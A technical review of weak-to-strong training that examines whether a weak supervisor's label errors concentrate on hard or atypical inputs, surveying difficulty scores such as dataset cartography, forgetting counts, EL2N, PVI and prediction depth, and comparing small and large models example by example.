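# Where weak models make their mistakes: evidence that errors concentrate on difficult and atypical inputs

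## Weak labels, class-level error rates and the question of where errors fall

Machine-learning classifiers usually learn from labelled examples, and some of the labels are wrong. In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels examples for a strong student, a more capable model that has already learned a great deal from pretraining on general data. The supervisor may be a small model, or a person working quickly or outside their expertise. The supervisor's labels are called weak labels. Researchers judge them against gold labels, which they have reason to trust and usually hold for only a small part of the data.

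Researchers usually summarize a weak supervisor by its error rate, sometimes reported separately for each class. These rates don't show which inputs the supervisor mislabels. One supervisor may mislabel one input in seven at random, while another may be reliable on most inputs and nearly always wrong about a few. The two can have the same error rate, but students trained on their labels may learn different things.

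### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the setup its present form at OpenAI. They were worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an assistant on people's ratings of its outputs. The method works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. A person judging a million lines of intricate code from a more capable system may be unable to, in which case that person is the weak supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats the problem as near, since models already write vast amounts of code. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, repeat a related warning that when AI agents do alignment research on tasks that are hard to supervise, people with flawed judgement can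 miss the agents' errors.

Burns and colleagues put a small model in the person's place, so that they could run the experiment without waiting for a superhuman system. They finetune a small pretrained model on gold labels and have it label a held-out set of examples. They finetune a large model on those weak labels. Then, for comparison, they finetune the large model on gold labels instead, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three results:

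PGR = (student accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy)

PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student's is 80% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, one that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. Published values range from roughly 0.1, on reward modelling in the 2023 experiments, to 0.97, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* for methods that AI agents found on a chat dataset.

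Such figures may not be comparable across papers, because papers do not always use the same baseline. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures improvement from the untrained student's score rather than the supervisor's. In one comparison, the supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after ordinary training on weak labels, and 81.2% after training on gold labels. The recovery is 12% by the paper's measure and 83% by the PGR formula.

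PGR is also an average over a test set, so two students with the same PGR may fail on different inputs. Burns and colleagues point out that the errors of today's weak models may differ in kind from the errors people will make when they supervise superhuman systems. Findings about small models apply to human supervisors only to the extent that the two sets of errors are similar.

### Flip rates and transition matrices

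The flip rate is the probability that a weak label differs from the correct one, over the whole dataset or within some part of it. A transition matrix holds more detail. It has a row for each true class and a column for each weak label, and each entry is a probability of the form

P(weak label | true class)

The entries on the diagonal are the chances of a correct label, and each row sums to one. For a collection of photographs, the matrix can show that labellers mistake trucks for automobiles much more often than for frogs. It has no room for the possibility that a blurred truck is easier to mistake than a sharp one. The class-level noise model assumes that such differences do not exist:

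P(weak label | true class, input) = P(weak label | true class)

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states the assumption in this form and derives the relation that makes it convenient. For any input, the probability of a given weak label is the sum, over the true classes, of the probability of that class times the matching entry in the matrix. The same matrix therefore links noisy labels to correct labels for every input, and a family of training methods called loss correction uses this relation. With K classes, the matrix has K² entries to estimate.

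*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes this assumption as standard in the literature and effective in practice, even when the noise may vary between inputs.

There is also a good theoretical reason to like the simplest version of it, in which every label in a two-class problem flips with the same probability r, below one half. Take a classifier with true error rate e. It disagrees with a noisy label either because it is wrong and the label is right, or because it is right and the label is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is

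e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

A classifier's expected disagreement with the noisy labels rises with its true error rate e, so the classifier that agrees best with those labels also makes the fewest real mistakes, in expectation. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) uses this to explain why a learner can still succeed by picking the classifier that best fits its data, provided it has enough examples. Uniform noise mainly increases the number of examples needed.

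### Errors that depend on the input

Without the class-level assumption, we need the full expression P(weak label | true class, input). Errors are input-dependent if their probability varies between inputs of the same class. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, gave two reasons to expect such errors: labellers are more likely to err on an input that resembles another class, and they are less reliable where they have seen few similar cases. They also warned that the overall error rate can be close to zero even when errors are concentrated in certain regions of the input space. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) similarly distinguishes random human slips in crowd-sourced labels from examples that people find hard to classify, and suggests that the slips are easier to fix.

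In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested the class-level assumption directly. They paid workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with three workers per image. They then split the images of each true class into five clusters by visual similarity and compared the labels that the clusters received. Under the class-level model, the distribution of labels should be the same in each cluster of a class, apart from chance, but it was not. Compared with synthetic labels drawn from the same average matrix, the difference had a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

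A p-value that small shows that the dependence exists but doesn't measure its size, which can be roughly checked from the published error rates. Each worker was wrong about 18% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the image, all three would have been right on about 56% of images, but they were all right on about 60%. So the mistakes do cluster on the same images, but only moderately, and some of the clustering must come from differences between classes. The practical effect was larger, as standard training produced models that were 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate with the human labels than with the synthetic ones, although a few noise-robust methods showed hardly any gap.

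Burns and colleagues also describe the errors of weak models as "instance-dependent" and much harder to address than uniform noise. Such errors are difficult to model. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that K² constants become K² functions of the input, and an image may have anywhere from ten thousand to a million dimensions. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, add that noisy labels alone cannot determine those functions. Suppose that weak labels for a certain kind of input are positive 65% of the time. Every such input may be positive, with the supervisor wrong on 35% of them, or only 65% may be positive, with the supervisor never wrong. The observed labels are the same in both cases, and only gold labels or some further assumption can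 distinguish them.

Researchers do make such assumptions. Cheng and colleagues require similar inputs to have similar matrices. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found lets the supervisor's error rates vary with a few features, including its confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it. That method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data but gave no measurable gain in a trial on a production model, which the researchers attributed to a weak signal from the base model.

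If the supervisor is a fixed model that always gives the same answer to the same input, its flip rate on each input is exactly 0 or 1. Its errors then depend on the input in a trivial sense, because they all fall on the inputs it gets wrong. To make a substantive claim about where errors fall, we have to group the inputs by some property measured without checking which weak labels are wrong, and then compare the groups' flip rates.

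### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The example has two balanced classes and three groups of inputs. Most inputs are easy, some are hard, and a small third group breaks a shortcut, which is a simple feature that predicts the label on most training data but fails on some inputs. For instance, a model that judges film reviews by counting words of praise does well except on sarcastic reviews. The third group is realistic. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reports that weak teachers often have systematic biases of this sort, tied to demographic factors or to how the data were acquired.

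| Group | Share of inputs | Weak flip rate | Wrong labels per 10,000 inputs | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 4% | 300 | 21% |
| Hard | 20% | 35% | 700 | 50% |
| Shortcut-breaking | 5% | 80% | 400 | 29% |
| All inputs | 100% | 14% | 1,400 | 100% |

The average flip rate is 14%, but no group in the table has a rate close to that. The hard and shortcut-breaking inputs make up a quarter of the data and account for 79% of the errors. If the groups have the same sizes and flip rates in both classes, the transition matrix has 0.86 in both diagonal entries and 0.14 elsewhere, the same as for a supervisor that flips every label with probability 14%.

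In the group with a 35% error rate, most weak labels are still correct, so a learner with enough similar examples can find the right one. In the 80% group most are wrong, and more data of the same sort only makes the wrong pattern clearer, so the reassuring argument about uniform noise no longer holds. Scoring against the weak labels can also favor the worse of two classifiers. A perfect classifier disagrees with 14% of the weak labels, while a classifier that is wrong on all the shortcut-breaking inputs and right on everything else disagrees with only 11%.

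Input-dependent errors do not always cause this reversal. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad range of input-dependent label flips, the inputs most likely to be positive under the correct labels are also the most likely to be positive under the noisy labels. In the example, the perfect classifier would have remained the best fit if the error rate in every group had stayed below one half.

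### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that weak supervisors make their mistakes on difficult cases contains at least three claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

The most basic claim is that a small share of the inputs accounts for most of the weak model's errors. Grouping the inputs and counting the errors can settle this without explaining why the errors occur. Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide indirect evidence with trust functions, small networks that read a supervisor's internal activations and estimate whether each of its labels is correct. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, a correct label received a higher score than a wrong one about 92% of the time. Errors this predictable are not random, but their predictability does not show what kind of question produced them. For example, a faulty labelling tool that swapped the classes on every photograph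 from one camera would also produce predictable, concentrated errors, even if anyone could classify the photographs.

Researchers need further evidence to show that the error-prone inputs are hard, ambiguous or atypical. An example is ambiguous if careful, informed people disagree about its label. An atypical example is unlike most others in its class, such as a member of a rare subgroup, but its label may be clear to anyone who knows the subgroup. To test the claim, researchers need a difficulty score that estimates how hard each example is to label or learn. The score must not be based on the weak supervisor's own mistakes, because "hard" would then just mean "mislabelled" and the claim would be true by definition.

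The last claim is that the strong model's residual errors, those it still makes after training on correct labels, fall on the same inputs as the weak model's errors. Error overlap is how far the share of inputs that both models get wrong differs from the share expected by chance. If one model is wrong on 20% of inputs and another on 10%, independent errors would coincide on 2%. Even if the weak model's errors fall on inputs that are difficult for it, the overlap may not be high. A chess puzzle that requires a long calculation may be too hard for a small model but routine for a large one, and on such puzzles a strong student has its best chance of overriding a bad label. Where both models fail, the student has no reliable knowledge with which to correct the label.

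Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show in a mathematical setting that a student's error can depend heavily on what it shares with its supervisors. In their two cases, the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest error lies outside what the student can represent. The theorem covers linear learners and squared loss, so for language models it is at most a suggestive parallel. The weak flip rates in the invented example are likewise compatible with a strong model that does well on the hard 20% and with one that fails on much of it.

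## How the difficulty of an example is measured

To find out whether a weak supervisor errs mostly on hard inputs, researchers need a difficulty score that does not depend on that supervisor's mistakes. People can rate the inputs, but this is slow and expensive. Since about 2018, researchers have more often trained a neural network on labelled examples and recorded how it handles each one. These scores cost less than human ratings, but they vary from one training run to the next and mix together several kinds of difficulty. Most of them are also built from a model's errors, so finding that models err on high-scoring examples may be nearly circular.

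### Dataset cartography

Training usually takes several passes through the data, called epochs. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that a network gave to each example's label at the end of every epoch. They then computed the mean of those probabilities, which they called confidence, and their standard deviation, which they called variability. For an input x with label y, over E epochs:

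confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ(y | x)

variability = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ(y | x) − confidence)² ]

Here pₑ is the probability that the network assigns to the dataset's label after epoch e, and the sums run over all epochs. Confidence is therefore low when the network gives a high probability to a different label. The three examples below are invented, and each has two possible labels.

| Example | Probability of the given label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
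|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 | Easy to learn |
| B | 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

The five probabilities for example B sum to 3.0, so their mean is 0.60. The squared distances from that mean sum to 0.26. Dividing by five gives 0.052, and the square root of that is 0.23.

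Plotting variability against confidence gives a map of the dataset. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, and hard-to-learn examples are low on both. Swayamdipta and colleagues called examples with high variability ambiguous. The regions have no fixed borders. In their experiments, the researchers ranked the examples and selected a portion, such as the third with the highest variability. They drew maps for four English-language datasets using RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and most examples in each dataset were easy.

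The name "ambiguous" is misleading, because it refers to variability in the network's confidence and not to disagreement between people. In SNLI, one of the four datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Part of SNLI has labels from five people per example, and there people agreed more on examples where the network's confidence was higher. Among examples of similar confidence, variability gave little further information about human agreement. Low confidence is therefore a better sign than high variability that people disagree about an example.

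### Training on one region at a time

Swayamdipta and colleagues next trained new copies of RoBERTa-large, each on a third of the data. Their main test was WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences in which the solver chooses between two nouns. They also tested the models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar problems by other researchers.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge |
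|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Highest-variability third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Models trained on only the third of the data with the highest variability did better on the independent test than models trained on all the data. Training on the easiest third gave worse results than training on a random third. The pattern was much the same on other datasets. On adversarially altered questions, for instance, models trained on the highest-variability third scored 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for those trained on the full data.

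The advantage disappeared when the subsets got small. The model still learned well from the 25% of examples with the highest variability, but with the top 17% or less it performed at chance, even after several restarts. Random subsets also gave worse results as they shrank, but they failed only at 1% of the data. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples, the model learned again, and on WinoGrande itself it beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size.

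Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, found a similar dependence on easy examples in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. They counted photographs that a network reliably learned early as easy and those it learned late as hard. A network trained on 500,000 hard photographs classified only 17% of easy test photographs correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on as many easy ones. Hard examples seem to be useful mainly when added to easy ones.

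Hard examples may also help one model and harm another. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) repeated the experiment on SNLI with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa-large. Training on the highest-variability third gave 88.9% accuracy, close to the 89.8% from the full data, but training on the hard-to-learn third gave only 58.6%. RoBERTa-large had reached 91.8% after training on its own hard-to-learn third of the same dataset. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspected that wrong labels were partly to blame. Wrong labels could explain the whole gap between the models only if RoBERTa-large's third contained far fewer of them. The study was a small student project with one result per subset, so the gap remains unexplained.

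### Other scores

Cartography averages over the whole of training. A cruder approach counts how often the network loses an answer that it once had. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, defined a forgetting event as a step at which an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified:

forgetting count = number of steps t at which the example is right at t and wrong at t + 1

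If we treat a probability above one half as a correct answer, example A has no forgetting events and example B has one, between the second and third epochs. The network never classifies example C correctly, and Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if they had been forgotten infinitely often. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the figure was 92%. Toneva and colleagues could remove about 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the least forgotten images, and train a network about as accurate as one trained on the full set.

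The early error norm, or EL2N, needs only a single moment in training. If p(x) is the vector of the network's probabilities and y is a vector with a one at the given label and zeros elsewhere, the score is the length of the difference between them:

EL2N = ‖p(x) − y‖₂

With two labels, this score is √2 times one minus the probability of the given label. After the first epoch it is 0.28 for A, 0.99 for B and 1.27 for C. Researchers compute it early in training, often at epoch 10 or 20, because a large network eventually fits nearly all of its training examples and the differences between their scores shrink.

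Both scores describe examples that the network is training on. Pointwise usable information, or PVI, is for held-out examples. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, finetuned one copy of a model normally and another copy on blank inputs, so that the second could learn only how common each label is. PVI is the number of bits by which the input improves the prediction of the given label:

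PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | blank)

Suppose there are three equally common labels. If the normal model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, PVI is about 1.4 bits. If the probability is 0.05, PVI is −2.7 bits, and the model would have done better without the input.

Prediction depth uses the network's layers instead of its output probabilities. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, took an image's internal representation at each layer, found the 30 training images with the closest representations, and let those neighbours vote on a label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every later vote matches the network's final answer:

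depth(x) = smallest l such that vote at layer k = final answer, for all k ≥ l

A clear picture of a common object may have a depth of zero, which means that its neighbours already agree when pictures are compared by their raw pixels. For a confusing picture, the neighbours may not agree until the last layer.

The remaining scores need many networks. A consistency score is the probability that a network gives the right label to an example when the example was not in its training data. A memorization score is the difference that including the example makes:

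consistency = P(correct | trained without the example)

memorization = P(correct | trained with the example) − P(correct | trained without it)

Suppose networks label a photograph of an ostrich correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training data and 30% of the time when it wasn't. The photograph's consistency is 0.30, and its memorization score is the difference, 0.65. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) covers a variant that finetunes a trained network on a second batch of data and records how soon the network forgets the original example.

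### Ambiguity, rarity and wrong labels

An example can be hard because people disagree about it, because it is rare, or because its label is wrong. These causes affect a weak supervisor's error rate differently. For example, if the gold label is wrong, an answer counted as an error may be correct.

Forgetting counts are high for mislabelled images, noisy images and images with unusual features. Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, and those images became the most forgotten in the set. When they instead added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images and left the labels unchanged, the distribution of forgetting events resembled the one from the random-label experiment. Correctly labelled images with unusual features also had high counts.

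Comparing an example's depth when it is in the training set and when it is held out gives more information about its difficulty. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 90% of the images, so each image was in the training set for some networks and held out for others. Mislabelled images tended to have a low depth when held out, because the network settled on another class in an early layer, and a high depth in training, because similar images had a different label. Blurred photographs and members of rare subgroups had high depths in both settings. Some images, such as those of ostriches, had a high depth only when held out. These were hard to classify but easy to connect to their class once the label was available.

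The table gives the readings we expect for each cause. We derived those for EL2N and memorization from the formulas, not from an experiment.

| Score | Disputed label | Rare but clear example | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartography | Low or middling confidence | Confidence rises late, if at all | Low confidence |
| Forgetting count | High | High | Highest |
| EL2N | Middling | Middling to high | Near its maximum |
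| PVI | Near zero | Near zero or negative | Strongly negative |
| Prediction depth | High in both settings | High when held out, variable in training | Low when held out, high in training |
| Memorization | Middling | High | High |

No row separates all the causes, and the last column is harder to interpret because an example that breaks a shortcut can look just like a labelling mistake. Baldock and colleagues found that correctly labelled photographs of birds flying against a blue sky had the same pattern of depths as mislabelled images, because the network quickly and firmly classified them as aeroplanes. Telling such examples apart from labelling mistakes requires further evidence or a person to check the label.

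### Agreement across runs and architectures

A difficulty score can help predict another model's errors only if it reflects more than the accidents of one training run. Separate runs do overlap heavily in which examples they get wrong. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, on ImageNet eight times, and stopped each run when it was right on half the training photographs. All eight runs were wrong on 248,551 photographs, compared with about 5,000 expected if their errors had been unrelated, and all eight were right on another 252,186. AlexNet, an older and much weaker network, was also slower to learn the photographs that all eight runs got wrong than those they all got right.

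In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) scored each ImageNet photograph by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over all epochs. The scores from 27 ResNet-50 networks and 22 AlexNet networks had a correlation of 0.87, even though AlexNet was wrong on 45% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn and then learned others. Single networks would agree less, since these scores average over many networks. The result also concerns the order of learning, so a stronger network can still end up correctly classifying many photographs that a weaker one gets wrong.

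The shared order depends on more than the photographs themselves. When Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, on CIFAR-10, its learning order correlated at only 0.35 with that of neural networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on one photograph at a time and found no significant difference in the number of steps needed to fit hard and easy ones, which averaged 41 and 43. They concluded that an example's hardness comes from its relation to the rest of the training data. This fits the idea that atypical examples are hard because few others help the network to learn them.

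Even among neural networks, the difficulty scores of some examples depend on the architecture. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained five image network architectures on CIFAR-10 many times and compared the scores of each image. For most kinds of score, the values on eight well-chosen images were enough to identify perfectly which of two architectures had produced them. Those images looked harder than the images with stable scores, so differences between architectures may be largest on the difficult examples this report is about.

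Kwok and colleagues also compared different scores. When they averaged over 40 runs, every pair of scores had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation. This suggests that the choice of score matters less than the number of formulas might imply. However, they compared the scores only on training examples, so they could not detect the contrast between training and held-out behaviour that Baldock and colleagues used.

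### How many runs a score needs

Difficulty scores from one run, or a few, are noisy. Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over two separate sets of five runs and compared the resulting rankings. The typical example moved by 3% to 10% of the length of the list. When they split each list into a harder and an easier half, 5% to 20% of examples switched halves. For most scores, hard examples varied more than easy ones.

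Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured reliability, the share of the differences between examples that would reappear in a new run. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, one run gave a reliability of 0.58 for EL2N and 0.84 for cartography's variability. Averaging K runs of a score with single-run reliability r raises this to

Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

EL2N needs seven runs to exceed 0.9 by this formula, while variability needs two. This kind of noise usually makes a real pattern look weaker rather than creating a false one. If some hard examples land in the easy group by chance and some easy ones in the hard group, the two groups' flip rates will look more alike than they are.

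The evidence on language models is newer and less encouraging. Li and Ni gave multiple-choice questions to 15 open models of up to 7 billion parameters, and varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. The difficulty of a question, estimated from one combination of wording and order, had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined the difficulty labels that developers give to problems when they train language models by reinforcement learning. With 32 sampled answers per problem, sampling again from the same model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that had seemed to come from different training runs. So a question that seems hard for a language model on one prompt, or in a few samples, may not be hard for it.

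Item response models offer a way to pool results from many models. They come from educational testing, and the simplest version gives each model j an ability a and each question i a difficulty d:

P(model j is right on question i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aⱼ − dᵢ))

In the simplest item response model, a language model with ability 0 has a 27% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly, and one with ability 2 has a 73% chance. Researchers have fitted item response models to language systems' results since at least 2018. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the method does not formally tie difficulty to the particular model under evaluation. The simplest version also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model, so researchers studying weak supervisors cannot use its scores to test whether the weak and strong models' errors overlap. Researchers can also fit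 item response models to human annotators' answers, which gives a measure of difficulty that does not depend on machines.

### The circularity objection

If we call an input hard whenever the supervisor gets it wrong, even random errors will look perfectly concentrated on hard inputs. Difficulty scores used in practice can have the same problem in a less obvious form. In a two-class problem with equally common labels, PVI equals 1 + log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. PVI is therefore negative exactly when p is below one half, which is when the model is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues listed the ten sentences with the lowest PVI in a test of grammaticality, and the model had misclassified all ten. This was to be expected from the scores alone, because the highest PVI on the list was −2.6, which means the model gave the correct label a probability below 17%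 each time.

PVI is computed on held-out data, but it is still circular if it comes from the model whose errors it is used to explain. Held-out data instead guards against memorization, which can make a network's behaviour on its training examples a poor guide to its behaviour on new inputs. In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels examples it did not train on, so a held-out score is the fairer comparison, but the score must also come from another model.

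Difficulty scores from one run of a network can be tested against the errors of a second run of the same network. If errors were purely random, the scores would not predict them, so successful prediction shows that errors depend partly on the inputs. The runs have to be separate because measurements from the same run can share chance errors. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the chance errors in two scores from the same run. In simulations, a correlation of about that size raised the apparent agreement between scores by 0.15.

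Two runs of one network still share a design and a training set. Hacohen and colleagues avoided the shared training set by splitting it into parts and training a separate group of networks on each. The groups learned the examples in a common test set in almost exactly the same order. Scoring difficulty with a model of a different design reduces the dependence further, and the agreement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 suggests that much of the pattern would remain.

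Prediction depth avoids the problem in another way, because it is defined by the network's own final answer, not the correct label. Baldock and colleagues found that accuracy was lower for images with greater depth on four image datasets. This result does not follow from the definition, since a network could in principle be wrong mostly on images that it settled early. The birds that look like aeroplanes are an exception, with low depth and frequent errors. In a separate test, the depth of an image in one network predicted how much 24 other networks would agree about it.

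Human ratings of difficulty are the most independent check on a machine supervisor. On SNLI, PVI broadly matched people's judgements of difficulty, and annotators agreed with each other more on examples where RoBERTa-large had high confidence. Chess puzzle ratings, which are based on players' results, are a similarly independent measure. But if the weak supervisor is a person, using ratings from the same group of annotators makes the measure circular again.

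Wrong gold labels can make errors appear to concentrate on hard examples, even when the difficulty scores come from unrelated models. Good models will tend to disagree with a wrong label, so the example will be scored as hard and the weak supervisor's correct answer will count as an error. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples were often mislabelled, so this could affect the group in which researchers look for errors. Researchers can address this by having people check the gold labels of the highest-scoring examples before computing a flip rate.

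AdaBoost would provide a difficulty score that is highly independent of a neural network, but the inputs it learns late are mostly not the ones that neural networks learn late. A score from other neural networks is closer to what we want to measure, but it supports a narrower claim, that weak models tend to fail on inputs that are also hard for similar models to learn.

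## Small and large models compared example by example

Researchers can see where a small model fails by giving the same examples to a small model and a large one and comparing their answers one by one. If the large model is ten percentage points more accurate, it may be right on every example the small model gets right, plus another 10% of the examples. Or it may correct the small model on 25% of the examples and make new mistakes on another 15%. In the second case, the small model's errors would be a poor guide to what is hard for better models.

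### Separating size from chance

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, made this comparison with BERT, a language model from 2018, mainly on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same task as SNLI. One BERT-LARGE did better than one BERT-BASE, the next size down, on 7% of examples and worse on 4.5%. But two copies of BERT-BASE that differed only in their finetuning seed, which sets the random choices made during finetuning, disagreed on about 8% of examples, even though their overall accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. Most of the differences between any one small model and any one large model could therefore be chance.

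To average out the chance differences, Zhong and colleagues pretrained their own models in five sizes: MINI, SMALL, MEDIUM, BASE and LARGE. MINI has 4 layers and LARGE has 24. For each size, they pretrained ten models with different seeds and finetuned each one five times, giving 50 models per size for each task. They then defined an example's instance accuracy as the probability that a model of a given size classifies it correctly:

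instance accuracy = P(correct | example, model size)

They estimated it as the share of the 50 models that were correct. On most examples, the models of a given size were either all correct or all wrong, but on a sizable minority they were split.

Even with 50 models per size, LARGE will look worse than MINI on some examples by luck. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues built a random baseline. They formed two groups, each containing half of the MINI models and half of the LARGE ones. Since the groups have the same make-up, any difference between them on an example is due to chance. They then chose a threshold, such as a drop of 40 points in instance accuracy, and counted the examples that passed it in the real comparison and in the mixed one. On average over the random seeds,

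share of examples on which LARGE is truly worse ≥ share with a drop in the real comparison − share with a drop in the mixed comparison

This holds because, if LARGE is truly at least as good as MINI on an example, a large apparent drop is at least as likely in the mixed comparison as in the real one. Any excess of such drops in the real comparison must therefore come from examples on which LARGE is worse.

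The proof requires independent runs, so the study combined the five finetuned copies of each pretrained model into one prediction, leaving ten predictions per example for each model size. LARGE's accuracy was at least 40 points below MINI's on 4.2% of MNLI examples, compared with 0.35% in the mixed comparison. LARGE was therefore worse than MINI on at least about 4% of examples, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. On about one example in 200, all ten MINI predictions were right and all ten LARGE predictions were wrong. Across MNLI and two other datasets, the lower bound on the share of examples where LARGE was worse ranged from 1% to 4%, and its gain in overall accuracy ranged from 2 to 10 points.

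Wrong gold labels account for part of this. One of the researchers checked a mix of MNLI examples on which LARGE was at least 90 points worse than MINI and other MNLI examples, without knowing which were which. The gold label was clearly correct for 66% of the examples that favoured MINI and 86% of the others. The researchers found no pattern in the correctly labelled examples that favoured MINI. On those examples, a strong student that trusted its own judgement over the weak label would usually be wrong.

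### How often a second run repeats an error

Zhong and colleagues also split each size's error rate into parts, which we can use to work out how repeatable the errors are. Suppose that a newly trained model errs on a certain example with probability e. Two independent runs will both err on it with probability e². Zhong and colleagues call e² the squared bias and report its average over the MNLI examples. The squared bias and the variances due to pretraining and finetuning seeds add up to the error rate. The chance that a second run repeats an error of the first is therefore

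P(second run errs | first run errs) = average of e² / average of e

For MINI, this is 0.203 / (0.203 + 0.017 + 0.036), or 0.203 / 0.256, which is 79%.

| Model size | Error rate | Both of two runs wrong | Second run repeats an error | Expected if errors were unrelated to the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 25.6% | 20.3% | 79% | 26% |
| SMALL | 23.2% | 17.9% | 77% | 23% |
| MEDIUM | 21.1% | 15.7% | 74% | 21% |
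| BASE | 18.7% | 13.4% | 72% | 19% |
| LARGE | 16.1% | 11.1% | 69% | 16% |

Most of a small model's errors therefore depend on the example rather than on the randomness of one training run. If a second MINI model relabelled the data, it would correct only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes. The repeat rate falls as models grow, but the rate expected by chance falls faster. A LARGE model is about 4.3 times as likely to repeat an error as expected by chance, and a MINI model about 3.1 times.

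An example that models of one size get wrong in every training run may not be hard. The runs may all have learned the same shortcut, which misleads them on examples a person would find simple.

Zhong and colleagues asked whether examples that improve between MINI and MEDIUM also tend to improve between MEDIUM and LARGE. The plain correlation was zero, but this is misleading because an example that MEDIUM always classifies correctly cannot improve further. Among examples on which MEDIUM had similar accuracy, the correlation was positive in all ten accuracy bands, from 0.03 to 0.33. For the closer sizes SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.40. They call this pattern momentum. Chance errors in the estimate of MEDIUM's accuracy push the two improvements in opposite directions, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher. Even so, an example's early improvement only modestly predicts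 how a larger model will perform on it.

### What pruned networks lose

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting its least important weights to zero. The pruned network keeps the original design and training data, so comparing it with the full network isolates the effect of having fewer weights. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image networks at each level of pruning. For each test image, they compared the most common prediction of the pruned networks with that of 30 full ones. On ImageNet, removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points but changed the most common prediction on 1,819 of the 50,000 test images. Removing 90% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the prediction on 5,136 images, about a tenth. Two sets of full networks would probably disagree on some images too, so part of the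 change, especially under light pruning, may be due to chance.

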